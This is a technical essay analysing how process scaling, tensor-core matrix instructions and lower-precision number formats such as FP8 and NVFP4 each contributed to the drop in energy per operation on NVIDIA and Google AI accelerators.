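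Dividing rated power by the number of transistors and the clock speed gives the average energy per transistor per clock cycle. It fell almost tenfold, from about 46 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule) for the K20X, with 7 billion transistors, to about 4.8 for the H100. This drop doesn't by itself support the larger number, because the average covers all transistors and most of them don't switch in any given cycle. If a larger share of the H100's transistors is idle, in memories or in units that the current program doesn't need, the average falls without any improvement in the switches themselves. Since NVIDIA had already used a good part of the gain to raise clock speed, idle transistors probably explain a lot of the drop.

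### Smaller gains for whole operations

TSMC's figures describe logic circuits at a speed that TSMC chose. An operation on a real chip also needs wires and memories, which improved less. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) updated Horowitz's table of energy per operation from 45 nm to 7 nm and found an average gain of a factor of 2.6.

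| Step | Gain from 45 nm to 7 nm |
|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 3.3 |
| Multiplication, depending on the format | 2.1–3.2 |
| Moving a bit a fixed distance along a wire | less than 2 |
| Reading on-chip memory (SRAM) | 1.3–2.4 |
| Reading main memory (DRAM) | 6.3 |

The gain for main memory comes from packaging (McLellan, 2021, summarizing a paper in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*) and has little to do with smaller transistors. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right next to the processor, which shortens the wires.

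Wire energy improved little because it scales with capacitance times voltage squared (CV²), and capacitance per millimeter hasn't changed. Only lower voltage helps, and going from 0.9 to 0.7 volts cuts the energy per millimeter by a factor of 1.65. Wires inside a multiplier get shorter as the multiplier shrinks, but wires that cross the chip don't, because designers use the saved space for more circuits instead of making the chip smaller. McLellan adds that slow wires led Google to replace the single large core of its first TPU with two smaller cores in each of the second and third.

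TSMC's figures multiply to 7.4 for the stretch from 28 nm to 7 nm alone. Google's 2.6 is about a third of that, even though it covers the same stretch plus an earlier generation. Google's engineers presumably measured at the voltages and speeds that a fast chip needs, so their table, like Dally's factor, describes transistors that designers had already pushed for speed. Google's range starts and ends about one generation before Dally's, and the two gains are nearly equal, which is the best independent support for his process factor.

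The 7 nm table is old, but nothing comparable seems to have replaced it for 5, 3 or 2 nm. John Hennessy, a computer architect and Turing Award winner, still used it in a January 2026 lecture at Stanford, and Lee and Bruck relied on the same figures two months later. The figures published since the table are for density, and SRAM density has almost stopped improving. AnandTech's table for the 3 nm generation lists the same SRAM cell size for N3E as for 5 nm, 0.021 square micrometers, while logic became 1.6 times as dense. TSMC says a typical whole chip, with half its area in logic, 30 percent in SRAM and 20 percent in analog circuits, became only 1.3 times as dense.

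Shrinking an SRAM cell shortens its wires, which reduces their capacitance, so a cell that stays the same size can save energy only through lower voltage or circuit design. Memory takes up much of an AI chip. On Google's second TPU, it occupies 44 percent of the silicon and arithmetic occupies 39 percent, according to Hennessy's slides. If process improvements mostly benefit arithmetic, and arithmetic used a small part of the energy to begin with, the energy saving for the whole operation must be well below what a foundry advertises for logic.

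How much process contributed to the drop in energy per operation depends on which estimate one accepts. The dense gain from the K20X to the H100 was 169-fold. On a log scale, a process factor of 2.5 accounts for 18 percent of that gain, the factor of 5 from wire spacing and voltage for 31 percent, and TSMC's 10.6 for 46 percent. The lower end seems closer to the truth, because the energy table, like the 169-fold figure, is based on operations, and because NVIDIA used so much of the process gain to raise clock speed. A fifth to a quarter would be a fair guess, though nobody outside NVIDIA can check it against measurements of the same circuit on both nodes.

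### The transistors that density added

So far "process" has meant energy per switch, but it can also cover everything that became possible once more transistors fit on a chip. The K20X has about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, roughly eleven times as many. Most of the increase comes from higher density and some from a larger die.

Dense throughput rose 503-fold because the clock is 2.5 times as fast, the chip has 11 times as many transistors, and it does about 18 times as many operations per transistor per cycle (these factors are rounded). On a log scale, the faster clock accounts for 15 percent of the gain, the added transistors for 39 percent, and the better use of each transistor for 46 percent.

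Architecture and number formats account for the last factor, 18. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's transistors by its FP16 operations per cycle and get 148,000 transistors per operation, which implies about 74,000 per FP8 operation. The same division gives 1.3 million per FP32 operation on the K20X. Plenty of room for improvement remains, since they estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800 transistors.

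On the broad meaning, process would get more than half of the throughput gain, since both the clock and the transistor count depend on it. On Dally's meaning, it gets an eighth of his thousandfold gain. Writing in 2026 about five generations of TPUs, Jouppi and colleagues mention a study that uses the broad meaning and attributes most of the benefit after an accelerator's first couple of generations to Moore's law. They reject its conclusion for Google's chips, but they also report that denser logic let Google enlarge the TPU's matrix units from 128 by 128 multipliers on the second TPU to 256 by 256 on Ironwood, the 2025 model. Over the same eight years, peak 16-bit throughput rose fiftyfold, while on-chip memory only quadrupled because SRAM density grew more slowly than logic density.

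The broad meaning is well supported for throughput per chip, because the H100's circuits would not have fit on a 28 nm die. The support is much weaker for energy per operation, because doubling the number of active transistors also doubles the power. If NVIDIA had built the H100's design in 28 nm and spread it over many dies, each FP8 operation would have used about 0.9 pJ by Dally's factor, 2.5 times as much as on the real H100. That would still have been 68 times as efficient as the K20X. The estimate leaves out the extra energy needed to move data between dies, so the true advantage over the K20X would have been smaller.

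Google's first TPU was a 28 nm chip, like the GPUs it was compared with, and had a single grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Jouppi and colleagues report that it delivered 30 times the performance per watt of those GPUs. The TPU could only run trained networks, mostly in 8-bit integers, and the comparison was Google's own. Even so, a thirtyfold gain without a better process is hard to reconcile with the idea that higher transistor density was what reduced the energy per operation.

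Higher transistor density made it practical to put so much computing capacity on one chip. A hypothetical 28 nm version of the H100, running at the slower clock of older transistors, would need nearly 30 dies the size of the K20X's to match one H100, and together they would draw about 1,750 W.

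## What specialized instructions and tensor units contributed

Google's 28 nm TPU used the same generation of transistors as the GPUs it beat. Part of its advantage came from 8-bit arithmetic, and much of the rest from making each instruction do far more work. NVIDIA's tensor cores also do more work per instruction. Dally credits "complex instructions" with a factor of 12.5, and his slides list the energy of four instructions, which allows a separate estimate of the gain.

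### Four instructions compared

A GPU without tensor cores performs one multiply-accumulate in several steps. It fetches the instruction from memory and decodes it to determine which unit should do what. It reads three numbers from the registers, two to multiply and the running total to add to. An arithmetic unit then does the calculation as a fused multiply-add, which rounds the result once instead of twice.

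Dally puts instruction fetch, decoding and operand reads at 30 pJ in total on a 45 nm process, and the FP16 arithmetic at 1.5 pJ, which is the sum of Horowitz's figures for an FP16 multiplication and an FP16 addition. Overhead therefore uses 95 percent of the energy, even though a GPU's instructions are simple compared with those of general-purpose processors, which predict where a program will branch and discard the work when the prediction is wrong.

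Doing more arithmetic per instruction lowers that share. A four-element dot-product instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products to a total, so it does four MACs for one fetch. Dally dated this instruction to NVIDIA's Pascal generation (2016) in a 2018 talk and to Maxwell (2015) in his Singapore lecture. Pascal is more likely for the FP16 version, since Del Sozzo and colleagues date NVIDIA's first FP16 hardware to that generation.

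The tensor core's instruction, HMMA, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the result to a third matrix in FP32. Each of the 16 elements in the result needs four MACs, so one instruction does 64. Dally puts the arithmetic at 110 pJ, which matches 64 FP16 multiply-adds (96 pJ) plus 16 FP32 additions, one per element (14.4 pJ). IMMA is the equivalent instruction for 8-bit integers.

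| Instruction | MACs | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Energy per MAC (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA, one FP16 multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 | 95% |
| HDP4A, FP16 dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 | 83% |
| HMMA, FP16 matrix multiply | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 | 21% |
| IMMA, INT8 matrix multiply | 512 (inferred) | 160 | 30 | 0.37 | 16% |

The last column differs from Dally's slide, which lists overheads of 2,000, 500, 22 and 16 percent. The first two are relative to the arithmetic alone, while the last two are relative to the total. Relative to the arithmetic throughout, the figures would be 2,000, 500, 27 and 19 percent. Dally used 27 percent for HMMA in 2018, according to Hart (2018), in *Bill Dally's talk transcript at ScaledML 2018, with video and slides*. When he showed the slide in 2021 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, the figure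 was 22 percent.

The slides don't give the number of MACs IMMA performs, but we can guess it from the energies. In Horowitz's table, an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition together take 0.3 pJ. If IMMA multiplies two 8-by-8 matrices, it performs 512 such MACs, which take 153.6 pJ, and 64 further additions bring the total to exactly 160 pJ. The same method gives the 110 pJ for HMMA.

The hardware suggests a count below 512 for IMMA. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes instructions that a warp, a group of 32 threads running in step, carries out together. The FP16 instruction on NVIDIA's Volta generation does 256 MACs per warp, four times Dally's 64, and the INT8 instruction on the following generation, Turing, does 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by the same factor of four gives 256 for IMMA. At 256, each MAC would use 0.74 pJ instead of 0.37,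 and the arithmetic alone would take twice the energy that Horowitz's table implies. The 512 is therefore the better reading of the slide, though it may not match the chip.

Most of IMMA's advantage over HMMA comes from its number format, which cuts the arithmetic energy per MAC from 1.7 pJ to 0.3 pJ. But the shorter format would have saved very little energy without the matrix instruction, because an 8-bit scalar MAC with 30 pJ of overhead would use 30.3 pJ, compared with 31.5 pJ for FP16.

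### Fourteen, or somewhat less

Going from the scalar instruction to HMMA cuts the energy of an FP16 MAC from 31.5 pJ to 2.2 pJ, a factor of 14.4. The dot product instruction contributes a factor of 3.5 and the matrix instruction a further 4.1. Dally's 12.5 is a little lower, so the table gives a plausible physical basis for a number that looked like a remainder in his list, although he does not connect the two in his slides.

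The reliability of the 14.4-fold gain depends mostly on the 30 pJ instruction overhead, which is uncertain. Lecture notes from Stanford (2024) describe the percentages as Dally's estimates "using academic numbers", so they are not measurements of an NVIDIA chip. If the overhead is h picojoules per instruction, the gain is 64 × (1.5 + h) / (110 + h). An overhead of 25 pJ gives 12.6, 20 pJ gives 10.6, and 10 pJ gives 6.1.

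The overhead of a scalar instruction is probably below 30 pJ, because a GPU issues each instruction to a whole warp, so one fetch and one decode serve 32 scalar multiply-adds. Dally acknowledged this in the 2018 talk and said he was leaving it out for simplicity. Matrix instructions also run across a warp, so their overhead is lower too, but that changes their energy per MAC much less.

Assigning the same 30 pJ to every instruction also ignores differences in the energy needed to read operands. A scalar FP16 multiply-add reads three 16-bit numbers, or 48 bits. HMMA reads two matrices of 16 FP16 numbers and one of 16 FP32 numbers, or 1,024 bits, 21 times as many. If the whole 30 pJ went into reading operands and every bit took the same energy, HMMA's overhead would be 640 pJ and the gain would shrink from 14.4 to 2.7.

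That is an extreme case, because wide reads use less energy per bit than narrow ones, and fetching and decoding an instruction use the same energy however much arithmetic follows. The true gain per instruction is probably between three and ten. It would be closer to ten if fetching and decoding make up most of the overhead, but nobody has published that breakdown.

### An experiment on a video encoder

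Stanford researchers, including Horowitz, had studied the same problem before NVIDIA built tensor cores. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2010), they customized a four-processor chip in stages to run a program that compresses high-definition video. They compared the results with an ASIC, a chip that can do only one job. The general-purpose design used about 500 times as much energy per frame as the ASIC.

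Each instruction used about 140 pJ on a 90 nm process, while the program's 8-bit to 16-bit integer operations needed only a few tenths of a picojoule. Eliminating instruction fetch and decoding alone would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even if only the arithmetic units had used energy, the total would have fallen by a factor of 20. Much of the remaining energy went to registers, caches, control circuits and the buffers between processing steps.

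Hameed and colleagues then added vector instructions, which apply one operation to 8 to 18 numbers at once, and fused common sequences of operations into single instructions. Together these cut energy tenfold, but the chip still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC. Even with more than ten operations per cycle, around 90 percent of the energy still went to overhead.

The large gain came from what Hameed and colleagues called "magic" instructions, which do hundreds of operations each. One compares two 256-pixel blocks in a single cycle to help find matching pieces of consecutive video frames. Ordinary registers could not supply pixels that fast, so they gave the unit its own storage, which can shift an image sideways or up and down without reading it again. Overall, energy fell 160-fold from the starting point, to within a factor of three of the ASIC. The arithmetic in the pixel-comparison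 step then took about 40 percent of the instruction's energy.

Hameed and colleagues expected the benefit to be smaller for floating-point programs, because floating-point operations use about ten times the energy of small integer ones. They thought a machine with ten floating-point units per instruction would already be close to its best possible efficiency. Based on Dally's numbers, this seems not to hold for FP16, where ten multiply-adds take 15 pJ and 30 pJ of overhead would still be two thirds of the total. Hameed and colleagues were right, however, that designers would move programs from floating-point to lower-energy integer arithmetic, and that overhead would then use most of the energy again.

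### Reusing operands

The video experiment also shows why a matrix unit saves energy on operand reads as well as instruction fetches. Vector instructions do many operations at once, but each operation still needs its own operands. In a matrix multiplication, each number is used in several MACs, so a matrix unit can read it once, keep it and reuse it.

Suppose a unit multiplies an m-by-k matrix A by a k-by-n matrix B and adds the result to an m-by-n matrix C. That takes m × n × k MACs. Each element of A takes part in n of them, each element of B in m, and each element of C in k. With 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit C, the unit reads 16/n + 16/m + 32/k bits per MAC if it reads each number only once.

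| Multiplication | Shape (m × n × k) | Bits read per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar multiply-add, all FP16 | 1 × 1 × 1 | 48 |
| Volta tensor core | 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Ampere tensor core | 8 × 4 × 8 | 10 |
| Matrix instruction on the H100 | 64 × 64 × 16 | 2.5 |

NVIDIA doesn't publish the internal wiring of its tensor cores, but researchers have worked out some of it from timing tests. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) proposes a design that fits the behavior of the Volta chips, in which two groups of threads use each tensor core. Each group has its own buffers for A and C, and the two share a buffer for B. The tensor cores also seem to read their operands through the same register connections as the integer and FP32 units, so NVIDIA would not have needed to build a new path into the registers.

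Google's TPU takes reuse much further with a systolic array, a design from the 1970s. Each unit in the first TPU's 256-by-256 grid has little more than a multiplier, an adder and some storage. On every clock cycle, a unit takes numbers from its neighbors, does one MAC and passes the numbers on. A value read once from memory can therefore take part in up to 256 MACs as it crosses the grid.

The units don't need their own instructions because a single bit travels through the grid with the data and switches each unit on when its numbers arrive. The wires are short because they connect only adjacent units. Jouppi says this arrangement reuses data more than 100 times and cuts overhead energy per operation more than tenfold. He counts control circuits and on-chip memory as overhead, as well as registers, so his figure covers more than Dally's 30 pJ and doesn't contradict it.

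A larger array spreads overhead over more MACs but is harder to fill. Multiplying a matrix with 300 rows on an array 256 wide takes two passes, and the second uses only 44 of the 256 rows, so the array is busy 59 percent of the time on average. An array 8 wide needs 38 passes but is busy 99 percent of the time. Dally told The Next Platform that the TPU's array is "way too big" and that 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 is about right for running trained networks. Google used smaller arrays on the second TPU but later returned to the original size.

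Idle multipliers use little energy apart from leakage, so an empty part of the array mostly wastes silicon. Dally's objection therefore matters less for energy per operation than for the cost of a chip.

### Tensor cores from Volta to Rubin

NVIDIA has released six generations of tensor cores since 2017. The early ones increased the size of the multiplication each core performs, and several later changes added support for more number formats.

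| Generation | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | 64 FP16 MACs per clock cycle in each tensor core |
| Turing | 2018 | INT8, INT4 and one-bit numbers |
| Ampere | 2020 | 256 FP16 MACs per cycle in each core; structured sparsity; more floating-point formats |
| Hopper | 2022 | FP8; matrix instructions that several warps carry out together |
| Blackwell | 2024 | FP6 and FP4 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Twice the throughput per cycle, from a larger k |

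A GPU groups its cores into streaming multiprocessors, blocks with their own registers and schedulers. Volta and Turing have eight tensor cores in each block. Ampere has four, but each does four times as many FP16 MACs, so the block's total doubled from 512 to 1,024 per cycle.

Sun and colleagues found that chips can nearly reach these rates. On an A100, they measured about 1,004 FP16 MACs per cycle in each block, 98 percent of the advertised 1,024. On a Turing chip, they measured about 1,013 with INT8 and 509 with FP16, so halving the bits roughly doubled the rate. But they had already loaded the data into memory next to the cores, so the results don't include the time spent loading it, which is the slowest part of a real program.

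The tests also showed that specialized instructions can perform poorly on later chips. Volta's 8-by-8-by-4 instruction no longer runs on the A100's tensor cores. The software translates it into ordinary instructions that run about ten times slower than a programmer would expect. An INT8 instruction that reaches nearly full speed on Turing reaches only about half the A100's peak. Programmers who want the efficiency of a new tensor core therefore have to rewrite their innermost loops for the matrix shapes it handles best, or use NVIDIA's libraries, which do this for them.

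The H100's Hopper architecture has an instruction for a 64-by-64-by-16 matrix multiplication, which takes 65,536 MACs. Even if fetching and decoding that instruction used 30 pJ, that would be less than a thousandth of a picojoule per MAC, so most of the remaining overhead must be in moving operands.

In that instruction, matrix C accounts for 2 of the 2.5 bits read per MAC. C's contribution depends only on k, which NVIDIA doubled on Rubin. Doubling k in Hopper's instruction would lower the total from 2.5 bits to 1.5. NVIDIA says the doubling on Rubin improves speed because a multiplication that takes four passes along k on Blackwell takes two on Rubin, so the program spends less time on loop overhead. Tensor cores now have far higher throughput than the scalar units. NVIDIA's specification for Rubin lists 4,000 trillion FP16 operations per second on the tensor cores and 130 trillion FP32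 operations per second on the scalar units.

### The overhead that remains

The matrix instruction was a very large improvement that NVIDIA cannot repeat, because most of the overhead is already gone. Overhead is 21 percent of HMMA's energy and 16 percent of IMMA's, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 1.27 for HMMA and 1.19 for IMMA. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11 percent, which limits the remaining gain to a factor of about 1.12.

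Dally has used these numbers to defend GPUs against more specialized chips. In 2018 he argued that a machine built only for matrix multiplication, such as the TPU, could be at most 27 percent more efficient than a GPU with tensor cores, and would be unable to run anything else. He made a similar case in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Future of GPUs*, saying that most of a tensor core's energy goes into the math.

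The 27 percent limit holds only if the specialized chip does the same arithmetic on the same data. The Stanford notes report that a dedicated matrix engine in Xavier, an NVIDIA chip for cars, was about twice as efficient as the V100's matrix instruction. Part of that gain came from switching off multipliers when an input is zero, which is unrelated to instruction overhead. The gain is still small compared with the 500-fold gap between the ASIC and a general-purpose processor in the video experiment.

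Dally's table also leaves out the energy that a chip uses regardless of which instruction it runs. Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026) measured this on real GPUs in *Wattchmen*. They ran 90 small test programs, each repeating a few instructions until the power draw settled, subtracted the power the chip draws without doing useful work, and solved a system of equations for the energy of each instruction. Predictions from these energies differed from the measured energy of larger programs by 11 to 14 percent on average on air-cooled V100, A100 and H100 chips.

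In most of those programs, about 40 percent of the energy on the V100 went to background power, which is idle power plus the power needed to keep shared parts such as caches switched on. The remaining overhead is therefore an even smaller share of the total. If instructions account for 60 percent of the energy, removing a 21 percent overhead from all of them would save about 13 percent of the total.

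Tensor cores also saved energy in a way the table doesn't include, by spreading the chip's background power over more operations. A V100 that is switched on but idle draws about 80 W, according to Tran and colleagues. At the 125 trillion operations per second its tensor cores can reach, that is 0.64 pJ per operation. At the 21.2 trillion its predecessor, the P100, could reach without tensor cores, the same 80 W would be 3.8 pJ per operation.

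This effect helps explain why later chips improved so much on the K20X, which had no tensor cores and used only about a quarter of its 60 pJ per operation on instruction overhead. Removing that overhead alone would have made the chip 1.33 times as efficient. The much larger gains NVIDIA's chips achieved also required clocks, leakage and idle circuits to use less energy per operation, and higher throughput per watt of fixed power accounted for part of that reduction.

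No comparable measurement exists for the newest instructions. Tran and colleagues had no test program for the H100's 64-by-64-by-16 multiplication, so they estimated its energy from the average of similar instructions. This instruction does most of the H100's work, and Dally's statement is still the only evidence for how its energy divides between arithmetic and overhead.

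## What lower-precision number formats contributed

Once tensor cores had spread each instruction's overhead over hundreds of multiply-accumulates, arithmetic used most of the energy. Shorter numbers reduce that energy, and Dally credits the move from 32 bits to 8 with a 16-fold gain, the largest of his factors. The energy of the arithmetic alone did fall by about that much. But the same move raises a given chip's specified throughput only fourfold, and language models that run in 8 bits instead of 16 typically save about a quarter of their energy, not the half that the specification implies.

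### Sign, exponent and fraction

In a floating-point number, the exponent sets a power of two and the fraction holds the digits after a leading 1. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give more precision. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². Three fraction bits can hold the .625 exactly, as a half plus an eighth. One fraction bit allows only 1.0 or 1.5, so 6.5 rounds to 1.5 × 2², or 6.

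Engineers name short formats by the number of exponent and fraction bits. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Worst rounding error | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% | 576 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.05% | 121 |
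| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% | 64 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% | 121 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% | 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% | 16 |
| INT8 | 0 | 7 | 127 | 33% | 64 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% | 4 |

The rounding errors apply to numbers well inside each format's range. INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced, and its rounding error is at most 0.4 percent near 127 but 33 percent at 1.5. FP4 has only 15 values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign.

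BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives more of them to the exponent and fewer to the fraction. As Jouppi (2024) explains in *ML*, Google's training software already saved storage by cutting FP32 numbers to their first 16 bits, which keeps the whole exponent and shortens the fraction. FP16's range was too small for this use. Google therefore built the second TPU to multiply BF16 numbers, keep every bit of the product and add in FP32. This gave the same results as the existing software with a smaller multiplier.

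NVIDIA's TF32 combines FP32's range with FP16's precision. The lower precision means multiplying fewer bits, but a TF32 number still occupies 32 bits in memory, so moving it takes as much energy as moving an FP32 number.

### Arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much as people do long multiplication, by multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adding up the results. Two 8-bit integers need 64 one-bit products, and two 32-bit integers need 1,024, or 16 times as many. In floating-point formats, the circuit multiplies only the fractions, each with its leading 1, and adds the exponents, so FP32 needs 24 × 24 one-bit products and FP16 needs 11 × 11.

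Real circuits follow this rule fairly well. Dally lists silicon areas next to Horowitz's energies, all for a 45 nm process. An FP32 multiplier takes 7,700 square micrometers and an FP16 one 1,640, a ratio of 4.7, close to the 4.8 predicted by counting one-bit products. The energy ratio is lower, at 3.4. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integer multiplication cuts energy 15.5-fold and area 12.4-fold. Addition works through the bits only once, so its energy and area grow in proportion to the width, and a 32-bit integer addition takes a little over three times the energy of an 8-bit one.

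The energy needed to store and move a number also grows in proportion to its bit width, since a 32-bit number needs four times as many memory cells and wires as an 8-bit one. Horowitz's table gives the following energies for the change in number format that Dally counts as a 16-fold gain.

| Step, at 45 nm | FP32 (pJ) | INT8 (pJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 3.7 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| Addition to a 32-bit running total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
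| One MAC | 4.6 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Reading one number from a small on-chip memory | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| One MAC with one such read | 9.6 | 1.55 | 6.2 |
| Reading one number from main memory | 640 | 160 | 4 |

So the factor of 16 is a fair description of the arithmetic, but part of it doesn't come from shorter numbers. The running total is 32 bits wide in both columns, and adding to it takes one-ninth the energy because the addition switches from floating point to integers. A MAC done entirely in 32-bit integers would take 3.2 pJ, so giving up floating point accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the shorter multiplication for the remaining factor of 10.7.

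The 169-fold gain in energy per operation is measured up to the H100's FP8 rate, and FP8 is still a floating-point format. If every FP8 product needed its own FP32 addition at 0.9 pJ, the gain over an FP32 multiply-accumulate could not exceed 5. Tensor cores avoid most of that addition energy by summing the products of a dot product before a single FP32 addition. Some of the energy savings from short formats therefore depend on tensor cores.

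Counting the energy used to read numbers from memory shrinks the gain further. With one read from a small memory for every MAC, the factor of 15.3 falls to 6.2. If the chip gets its data from main memory for every operation, the factor falls to almost exactly 4, which matches NVIDIA's specifications. On a log scale, 15.3 would be 53 percent of the dense 169-fold gain, 6.2 would be 36 percent and 4 would be 27 percent.

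### Twice the throughput for half the bits

Halving the bits usually only doubles specified throughput, as on the H100, and Del Sozzo and colleagues leave FP8 and FP4 out of their trend lines for that reason. The limit is probably how many operands the registers can supply. A multiplier for half as many bits takes about a quarter of the space, so four times as many would fit, but the same wires from the registers deliver only twice as many numbers. NVIDIA's experimental 5 nm chip also doubles its throughput, from 512 MACs per cycle in 8 bits to 1,024 in 4 bits.

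Del Sozzo and colleagues note one exception, NVIDIA's 2025 flagship B300, which reaches about 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8, a ratio of 3.1. At its rated 1,100 W, that is 0.08 pJ per FP4 operation and 0.24 pJ per FP8 operation. The chip has very few FP64 units for its size, and NVIDIA may have used the space for more FP4 multipliers.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also reports that FP4 runs at twice the speed of FP8 on the GB200, which uses the B200's generation of chips, and at three times the speed of FP8 on the GB300. Six-bit numbers run no faster than 8-bit ones on either system, so they save only memory and data movement.

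To quadruple throughput by halving the bits, a chip would need more wiring or more reuse of each number it reads. The B300 gets part of the way to that fourfold gain. The gain from FP4 therefore depends on the chip, which is one more reason to treat Dally's later factor of 32 as a round number.

### Scale factors

Nonzero FP4 values range in magnitude from 0.5 to 6. Software fits data into this range by dividing each group of numbers by a common scale factor and rounding the results, a process called quantization. It keeps the factor so that the chip can multiply it back in later.

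Suppose a group holds 0.1, −0.4, 1.1 and 3.0. Dividing by a scale factor of 0.5 puts the largest number at 6, and the group becomes 0.2, −0.8, 2.2 and 6. The nearest FP4 values are 0, −1, 2 and 6, which stand for 0, −0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. An unusually large number can make small numbers in its group round to zero. If this group also contained a 12, the scale factor would have to be 2, and −0.4 would become −0.2 and round to zero.

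One remedy is to give up on the largest numbers. Dally calls this optimal clipping. If B bits cover the range from −s to s, the levels are 2s/2ᴮ apart, and the average squared rounding error is a twelfth of the spacing squared, or s² × 4⁻ᴮ/3. Any number x outside the range becomes s or −s, with a squared error of (|x| − s)². A smaller s reduces the rounding error and increases the clipping error. The total is lowest when

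s = E[|x|; |x| > s] / (4⁻ᴮ/3 × P(|x| ≤ s) + P(|x| > s)),

where P is the share of numbers that meet the condition and E adds up the sizes of those beyond s as an average over all of them. The formula has s on both sides, so software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until s stops changing.

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. For numbers that follow this distribution and have an average absolute value of 1, the formula gives a clipping limit of 9.9 with 8 bits and 5.0 with 4 bits. The 8-bit format then clips about one number in 20,000, and the 4-bit format clips about one in 150.

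The other remedy is to make the groups smaller, so that an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. VS-Quant, which NVIDIA researchers proposed in 2021, uses a separate scale factor for every 16 to 64 numbers. Dally reports that supporting it added 0.8 percent to the energy of the 5 nm test chip, and that the chip ran the language model BERT in 4 bits with negligible loss of accuracy.

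The industry then standardized the idea as microscaling, or MX, formats. MXFP4 uses one 8-bit scale factor for every 32 FP4 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, a factor of about 0.52 would map it to 6, the largest FP4 value. MXFP4 has to round that factor up to 1, so 3.1 becomes 3 and the block never uses the two largest FP4 values, 4 and 6.

NVIDIA's own NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers and stores each block's scale factor in FP8 (E4M3), which can come much closer to 0.52. E4M3 covers a smaller range than powers of two, so a second factor, in FP32, scales the whole table. The tensor core multiplies 4-bit numbers, adds up the products within a block and applies the block's scale factors once to the sum.

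| Format | Numbers per scale factor | Bits per number, with scale factors | Storage compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8.25 | 3.9 times smaller |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 7.5 times smaller |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 7.1 times smaller |

The scale factors add some work as well as taking up space. During training, the chip has to read the whole table twice, once to find the largest number, which determines the table-wide factor, and again to convert the table. For running a finished model, NVIDIA fixes that factor in advance.

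Software has to manage the scaling. NVIDIA calls its solution the Transformer Engine, after the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It arrived with the H100 and combined FP8 tensor cores with software that tracks the range of values in each layer and sets scale factors to suit. The name now also covers a library of NVFP4 routines. The 0.8 percent from the test chip does not include this software work, so it is a lower bound on the overhead of scaling in a real program.

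### What a 4-bit operation is worth in training

A shorter format does the same work as a longer one if the model reaches the same quality after the same number of operations. This is harder to achieve in training, because a model learns from many tiny corrections (gradients) that easily round to zero. Researchers compare training runs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of a word.

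In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The NVFP4 run's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the FP8 model scored 62.62 and the NVFP4 model 62.58. The NVFP4 model did better on school mathematics problems, 92.3 against 89.1, and worse on two programming tests, by 2.5 and 3.2 points. NVIDIA suspects noise in the programming scores, which is plausible, but noise could also explain the higher mathematics score.

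NVIDIA needed several additional techniques to train mostly in FP4. It rounded gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that 2.3 became 2 70 percent of the time and 3 otherwise, and the errors averaged out. It mixed neighboring numbers before some of the multiplications to spread out the outliers. It also kept 16 percent of the linear layers, which do nearly all the matrix multiplication, in BF16. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged: the loss shot up and the model stopped learning.

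Those BF16 layers slow the run considerably. On a GB200, a BF16 operation takes four times as long as an FP4 one, and an FP8 operation takes twice as long. If every linear layer does the same amount of arithmetic, the NVFP4 run takes 0.84 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.48 units of time, and the FP8 run, which kept about 5 percent of its layers in BF16, takes 2.1. The speedup is therefore about 1.4-fold, compared with twofold in the specification. On a GB300, the same calculation gives about 1.75-fold, compared with a specified threefold. NVIDIA found that keeping only the last four blocks of the network in BF16 also worked, which would raise the GB200 speedup to about 1.75-fold.

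The 12-billion-parameter run did not measure speed or energy. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA's earlier work only simulated NVFP4 by converting numbers to the format and back.

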